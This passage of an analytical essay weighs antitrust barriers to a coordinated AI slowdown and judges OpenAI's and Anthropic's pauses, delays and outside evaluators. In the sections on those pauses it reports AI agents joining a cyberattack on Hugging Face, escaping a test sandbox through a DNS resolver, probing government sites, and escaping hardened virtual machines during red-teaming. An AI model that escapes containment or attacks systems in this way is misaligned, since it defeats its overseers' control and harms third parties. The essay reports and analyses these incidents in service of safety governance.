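Plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that the companies agreed on anything. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that plaintiffs must present facts suggesting an agreement, not just show that competitors behaved alike. None of the four leaders named a speed or a starting date in September. The companies' obvious defense is that their leaders expressed a shared opinion and promised each other nothing. That defense would be awkward for anyone who took the statements as promises, because it comes close to the view that they were empty talk. The working group could pose a more serious legal problem for the companies if its members discussed pace, but nobody has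 established in court that they did.

The plaintiffs object to the labs' arranging a slowdown among themselves. They do not object to a lab that slows down alone, or to companies that ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Stan notes that they do not call the safety concerns fake, so the suit does not depend on the leaders being insincere.

According to Levine, the plaintiffs had served all four companies by October 3, but none had answered. The companies' answers were due on October 14 and 15. The first case conference is set for December 23, and the court had not certified a class when Levine wrote.

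### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them with a narrow waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI could start work on shared safety requirements without waiting for an exemption or a new law. The companies then seem to have asked for more than Amodei had. They approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

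Some senators had already sought limited antitrust exemptions for the labs. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bipartisan bill backed in July by Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would have exempted labs that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption at one stage of work on the annual defense bill. Congress had not enacted any exemption when the subscribers sued. Even if it had, an exemption for sharing information about threats would not have allowed the labs to agree on a pace.

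The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their businesses from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hawley, who had questioned Altman about the pause letter in 2023, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

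Ferguson's suspicion is understandable, but the two requests are compatible. Legislation is slow, and someone who feared a catastrophe within a year might want permission to act before a law passed. A law would burden the companies more, though, because it would force them to slow down, while an exemption would only allow them to.

The leading AI labs could profit from a joint slowdown even if they didn't care about safety. Suppose each of two labs earns $30 billion a year and spends $20 billion on developing new models, mostly to avoid losing customers to the other. If one halved its spending alone, it would save $10 billion but might lose most of its customers. If both halved it, each would save $10 billion and keep its customers, at least until a third lab caught up. The charge that the labs want to keep out competitors is only partly right, because smaller rivals would catch up if only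 the four leading labs slowed down.

This makes it more believable that the leaders would slow down if rivals did, because even a selfish lab might keep its side of such a bargain. For the same reason, their offers are weaker evidence that they care about safety. A leader could distinguish concern for safety from a wish to save money by asking for an exemption that required government observers at every meeting, published minutes, an expiry date and a promise to spend the savings on safety research. A company that only wanted to save money would find such an exemption much less attractive.

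Some critics thought the labs should get no exemption on any terms. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout grouped the request with the industry's wish for its own regulator and for federal law to override state laws. She argued that all three would free AI companies from ordinary law just as they were announcing that their products might cause mass destruction. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and instead proposed a structure for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

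Hanley and Rao's charge is stronger if the labs could have had useful talks without an exemption. Most of the Chamber's contributors thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested a standard-setting organization, but another warned that industries have long written anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, for example, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipe, which they called a fire hazard.

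### Asking the government together

Competitors may lawfully act together to ask the government for a rule. The Supreme Court established this in 1961 in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*. A group of railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt long-distance trucking. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint efforts to influence legislation, even when the companies want to harm their rivals.

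The protection doesn't cover a sham, such as filing baseless objections only to tie up a competitor. It also doesn't cover a private agreement that companies carry out while they wait for an answer. The steel pipe makers lost because they had influenced a private association, not a legislature, even though many states routinely turned the association's code into law.

The four labs could therefore have jointly asked Congress for a specific limit on speed or capability, provided they did not start applying it by agreement beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic did both endorse the request to the government in *Pacing the Frontier*, but that request was for tools rather than a limit.

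### What a business review letter can do

Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a detailed plan before they carry it out. The department may reply with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue. In April 2020, it promptly cleared a plan by medical distributors to work together on supplying protective equipment during the pandemic. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.

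A favorable letter would greatly reduce the risk of prosecution, and a judge might take it into account, but it would not make a slowdown legal. The department could change its mind, and states and private plaintiffs could still sue, so the subscribers could have gone ahead with their case. The administration would probably have been unsympathetic, since it had dismissed the exemption as an attempt to keep out competitors. One of the Chamber's contributors thought such a letter well suited to the problem but doubted that the current agencies would handle it well.

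The labs would still have had good reason to apply. Applying would have required them to describe a plan with participants, limits and means of inspection, and none of their public proposals had all three. A refusal would also have given the leaders an answer to critics who said they were using the law as an excuse.

| Route | Legal position | What it needs from officials | Use by early December 2026 |
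|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down alone | Lawful | Nothing | Some temporary pauses and delays |
| Agree on safety tests and incident reports | Probably lawful if narrow | Nothing, though guidance would help | Joint work by three labs, and regular meetings promised in the White House accord |
| Ask for a common limit together | Protected | A law or regulation to make the limit binding | A joint call for tools, but no joint proposal for a limit |
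| Request a business review letter | Lawful | A favorable reply | No publicly known request |
| Seek an exemption | Asking is protected | A vote in Congress | Sought, but opposed by the administration |
| Agree privately on a common pace | Doubtful, and possibly illegal per se | An exemption to make it safe | No announced agreement |

The president approved the accord's meetings, but that approval gives the companies little protection if they discuss how fast to develop AI. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

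### How much the law explains

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the last step of Amodei's plan for democratic countries, a binding agreement among companies on how fast to develop AI. Individuals who violate section 1 of the Sherman Act can go to prison for up to ten years. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for clear cases such as secret price-fixing, but an executive might hesitate to rely on that practice when the president is hostile to pacing.

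Fear of damages is a weaker explanation. A 20% chance of paying $1.8 billion has an expected cost of $360 million. A company willing to give up several billion dollars in revenue by slowing down would probably accept that cost too.

The legal risk also gives a sincere leader a reason to be vague. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal that the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC did not need the rival to accept before bringing the case. A lab's lawyers might well tell its chief executive not to announce that the company will stop at a certain score if Google and OpenAI do.

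The leaders' failure to name a limit is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than it first appears. For example, legal advice might cut the share of sincere leaders who would name one from 40% to 20%, while the share of insincere leaders who would stayed at 10%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a leader was sincere would then lower that to about 47% if the leader named no limit. Without the legal advice, they would lower it to 40%.

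But the legal risk comes from inviting or making an agreement, so a leader could avoid most of it by slowing his own lab unconditionally and leaving his rivals to decide what to do. Since the law doesn't stop a lab from going first, a leader who offers to slow down only if rivals do must have some other reason for not doing so, most likely the fear of losing ground to competitors.

Some of the leaders' actions also make the law a poor excuse for not slowing down. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and three of the labs were already working together. They could all have asked Congress for the same limit without an exemption, but in November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proposals for different limits.

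## Pauses, delays and inspectors that cost the companies something

A lab doesn't need an exemption to slow down on its own. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their newest models for weeks. Both had already written down when they would hold back and when a rival's conduct would free them from having to.

### Safety policies and their escape clauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards OpenAI must have in place before it releases a model or, if the model is dangerous enough, continues developing it. In April 2025 the company added a clause allowing it to relax these requirements if another frontier lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its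 safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

The clause makes some sense for misuse. If a rival's unguarded model creates a 5% chance that someone carries out a catastrophic attack, a second unguarded model of equal ability might raise the chance only to 5.2%, because the attackers already have the first. This reasoning fails for accidents. A rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to escape, so each lab that relaxes its safeguards adds a separate danger.

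A lab with a competitor clause stays careful until a rival stops being careful. This is safer than offering to slow down if rivals do, because the lab is cautious by default instead of racing until others act. But safety standards can still keep falling, because one careless release lets every other lab drop to just above that level, and the next careless release then starts from a lower point.

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safety measures in place in time. A 2024 version let the company lower its requirements if another developer was passing the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

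In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The revised policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued.

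The new condition fits the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team has the most room for caution. But if every lab adopted it, a lab that did not want to delay could claim that another was ahead, and the claim would be easy to believe when the labs are a few months apart. The history also fits the cheap-talk reading well. The promise was easy to keep in 2023, when no model was near the thresholds, and Anthropic withdrew it when keeping it might have become difficult.

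Anthropic announced the change openly and promised regular public reports on its models' risks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were being used, and METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. Anthropic later gave METR much more access, though a company that wanted its reports only as advertising would have had reason to avoid such a reviewer.

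### What the two companies did

| Act | Dates in 2026 | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | From late July | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face and a new model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI's second training pause | Announced September 25, over by October 23 | About four weeks | An agent reached the internet during a test |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Promised September 12, at work by October 15 | Continuing | Outside checks on its safety practices |
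| Anthropic's pretraining delay | From November to January | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Announced November 30 | 14 days for each model | A first step toward a speed limit |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases of new frontier models | Announced November 30 | Until its misuse filters improve | Misuse |

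Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. The companies described the harm as falling behind rivals, not as a sum of money, so outsiders have to estimate how large each sacrifice was.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause in training lasted two weeks, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). By Kahn's dates, the pause was already over when OpenAI gave its reasons on August 18. One reason was the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part. The other, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking.

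That second reason matters because the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for "Critical" models during development, not only before release. OpenAI may therefore have been keeping a written promise to its own disadvantage. But a lab determined to race would probably have stopped too. It could hardly have kept running agents that attacked other companies without inviting lawsuits and government action, and it would have needed time to repair its controls anyway.

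On the day of the announcement, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime," according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). He did not say how far OpenAI would go on its own.

The second pause followed a much smaller incident. On September 20, an OpenAI agent was being tested on how well it could search for information, without access to the internet. It found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used this to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. Micah Carroll said it also stopped all inference on them, so nobody could run them. The company would not resume until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack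 a system to find its weaknesses.

This is better evidence of caution than the July pause. A lab intent on beating its rivals could have blocked the resolver and resumed within days. Stopping inference also deprives researchers of their best models, a loss that grows as AI does more of the research.

But OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. On the day it disclosed the escape, it said it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Transluce, an outside research firm, had found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. Lawmakers were calling for a slowdown, and a voluntary pause may have looked like the easiest way to avoid a compulsory one. The pause also did not stop OpenAI from launching new products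 four days later.

By October 23 OpenAI had resumed training, with tighter security and no internet access for the models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had used its strongest models to attack the new defenses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Amodei thinks this kind of work makes a slower pace worthwhile.

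The September escape also suggests that the first pause was too short. OpenAI decided in August that its safeguards were good enough, and another agent escaped about five weeks after it announced them. OpenAI again set its own test for resuming in October. The company told Condon that it expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. That commitment is more candid than most, but it leaves the timing and length of any pause to OpenAI.

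### Inspectors inside Anthropic

Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and about five weeks later, on October 15, it announced that a team from METR had started work. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wanted evaluators to own no equity in the company they examined.

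METR sent six people to Anthropic, and they may publish their conclusions without a veto from the company, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

The first major result showed how broad that exception could be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

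That is a reasonable concern even for a company that wants a slower race, since publishing the best methods would speed up everyone else. A company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would say the same thing. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so Anthropic could not hide the redactions. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check whether METR chose the right one. They also cannot repeat an analysis whose main evidence is secret. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, had said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

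Before the team arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Gyges said METR had too few staff, had no authority that Anthropic could not take away, and was too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a shared research center that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges thought the proposal looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

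METR's criticism in May is some evidence that these ties do not keep it quiet. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Anthropic can dismiss the evaluators, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

Admitting six inspectors costs Anthropic little money. The bigger deterrent is the risk that they find something embarrassing, which is greatest for a company that plans to break its promises. Admitting them is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic intends to keep its promises than the expense alone suggests, as long as they can report what matters. A rival deciding whether to slow down would need only a few facts, such as whether a large training run is under way and when it began. METR could confirm these without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

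### The six-week delay

Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of security and alignment than it had in place at the time. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because the American labs are so close to one another and are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, the delay would use up half of that lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

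The AI Futures Project's estimate is very different. Lifland reports that in the group's simulation of AI progress, a six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The rest of AI research and development continues during the simulated pause, so researchers can keep improving their methods and training existing models further, and the postponed run starts from a better position. On these figures, Anthropic would recover about 94% of the lost time.

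The two estimates measure different things. Amodei was writing about Anthropic's position in the market, where releasing a model six weeks late could mean losing six weeks of sales. The AI Futures Project was estimating how much extra time the world would get before AI becomes dangerous. Both figures could be right, in which case the delay hurts Anthropic much more than it improves safety. But if continuing research makes up nearly all the lost time, Anthropic also falls only a few days behind in the part of the race that Amodei says worries him most.

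The simulation doesn't count what Anthropic might do with the six weeks. Better protection for the model's weights, the files needed to copy it, could prevent its theft whenever it arrives. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. That could slow the company for longer than the delay.

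Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether this was a real delay. Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation and already planned to use its chips for later training until January. A third commenter, Jacob Young, expected that someone inside the company would expose such a trick.

This doubt changes how much the announcement should persuade anyone. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that a leader is sincere. If 95% of sincere leaders and 85% of insincere ones would pause after an incident as serious as the one at Hugging Face, such a pause should raise the observer's confidence only to 53%. A six-week delay without any incident would be stronger evidence if outsiders could check it. If 40% of sincere leaders and 10% of insincere ones would then order one, confidence should rise to 80%. If nobody can check, an insincere leader can announce a delay that was already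 in the schedule. If 30% of insincere leaders would do that, confidence should rise only to 57%.

The METR team is well placed to judge the delay, because its members could see when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining and what its chips did instead. But in October Anthropic listed computing and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information. It may therefore have to reveal some of these details to get full credit for the delay.

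### The waiting period and the release hold

Anthropic's 14-day wait sounds like a smaller sacrifice than the one-time, six-week delay to a training run, but it could achieve more because it would recur with each new model that "advances the frontier". It would also matter more as the models did more of the research.

Lifland estimates that keeping to the wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These delays are several times the effect of the training delay, but still small compared with the years he thinks safety requires. The estimates are very uncertain and assume that Anthropic keeps to a rule it has adopted only as an experiment.

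A company determined to race would be reluctant to accept the wait if it relied on its newest model for research. It might still agree if it could quietly drop the wait later, or apply it so narrowly that few models counted as advancing the frontier. Outsiders cannot see which model an Anthropic researcher is using, but embedded evaluators with access to internal tools might be able to.

The hold on general releases is easier to check, because anyone can see whether Anthropic has put a new frontier model on sale. It also directly costs the company revenue. But Anthropic decides when its misuse filters are good enough, and the word "general" may leave room for sales to selected customers. Except during the two-week wait, the company can still use an unreleased model internally, so the hold does little to slow recursive self-improvement.

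A lab racing its rivals might want to hold back a model for a while. Rivals cannot train their own models on the withheld model's answers, and the lab avoids blame for attacks that customers might have carried out with it. These advantages probably do not outweigh the lost sales for long. The hold will be weak evidence about Anthropic's motives if it lasts only a few weeks, and much stronger evidence if it lasts for months while competitors launch comparable models.

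### A resignation and three dismissals

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is often cited as evidence against the company. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Giving up the shares makes his fear credible, though he kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

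But Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would have to. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, which is close to the structural reading. He added that people inside the company sometimes seemed too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped to justify pushing ahead. Its leaders may therefore sincerely believe they have less room to slow down than they do.

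Evan Hubinger's reply was in some ways more damaging than the resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan. If Hubinger was right, a six-week delay that began two months later can improve security and correct known faults, but it is unlikely to produce one.

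On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they communicated with METR, an evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

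Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or the three dismissed researchers are right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company can value outside evaluation and still punish employees who ignore its rules on confidential information. But less than four weeks earlier, Altman had promised to let embedded evaluators into OpenAI. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and the researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, staff who are unsure of the rules may now say less.

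The dismissals also weaken Young's argument that a whistleblower would expose a false pause. Young made the argument about Anthropic, but at any lab it depends on employees taking the risk of speaking. Coxon gave up shares to speak, and someone with more valuable shares, or without another job to go to, might stay quiet.

### What a lab can do alone

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for about six weeks in total between July and October, and Anthropic planned to delay its next pretraining run for at least as long. Neither waited for a law or for a promise from its rivals. This shows that a lab can slow down alone for weeks, though the claim that no lab can may still be true for a slowdown of a year.

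The two companies' delays also partly cancel out. RogerDearnaley observed that OpenAI had already been forced to slow down by about as much as Anthropic now planned to. Anthropic would therefore give back only the time it had gained on OpenAI, though it could still lose ground to Google and SpaceXAI. This makes its delay a smaller sacrifice than it would have been in June. It also suggests that labs could take turns slowing down without signing an agreement, each using a rival's pause as a chance for its own.

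RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop completely by arguing that a leader might think there is an 80% chance that things go well if his own lab builds the most powerful systems quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping would lower the chance to 60%.

The same beliefs can favor a short delay. Suppose the leader's lab has a 50% chance of getting there first and an 80% chance of success if it does, and the overall chance of a good result is 70%. If a delay cuts the lab's chance of being first to 45% but raises its chance of success to 84%, the overall chance rises to about 71%. A leader who reasons this way should keep delaying until the loss of position outweighs the gain in safety, whatever his rivals promise. The weak point is his assumption that his lab is the safer one, because all four leaders could believe that about their own labs and they cannot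 all be right.

Amodei also concedes in a footnote that a lab can still lead others toward safer practices when it is not in front, though with less influence. Responding to this point, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic's approach makes other labs race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and that its standards are still badly inadequate. He is unsure how to judge the company's sacrifices, because sometimes it does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes it doesn't, and sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

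In November, Amodei suggested that the law should make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and let an agency lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. The gap between the two waits gives a rough idea of how much Amodei thinks competition limits him. A sincere leader who feared losing his lead might well adopt a short wait alone and ask for a long one for everybody. An insincere leader could ask for the same law, but would have less reason to adopt the 14-day wait.
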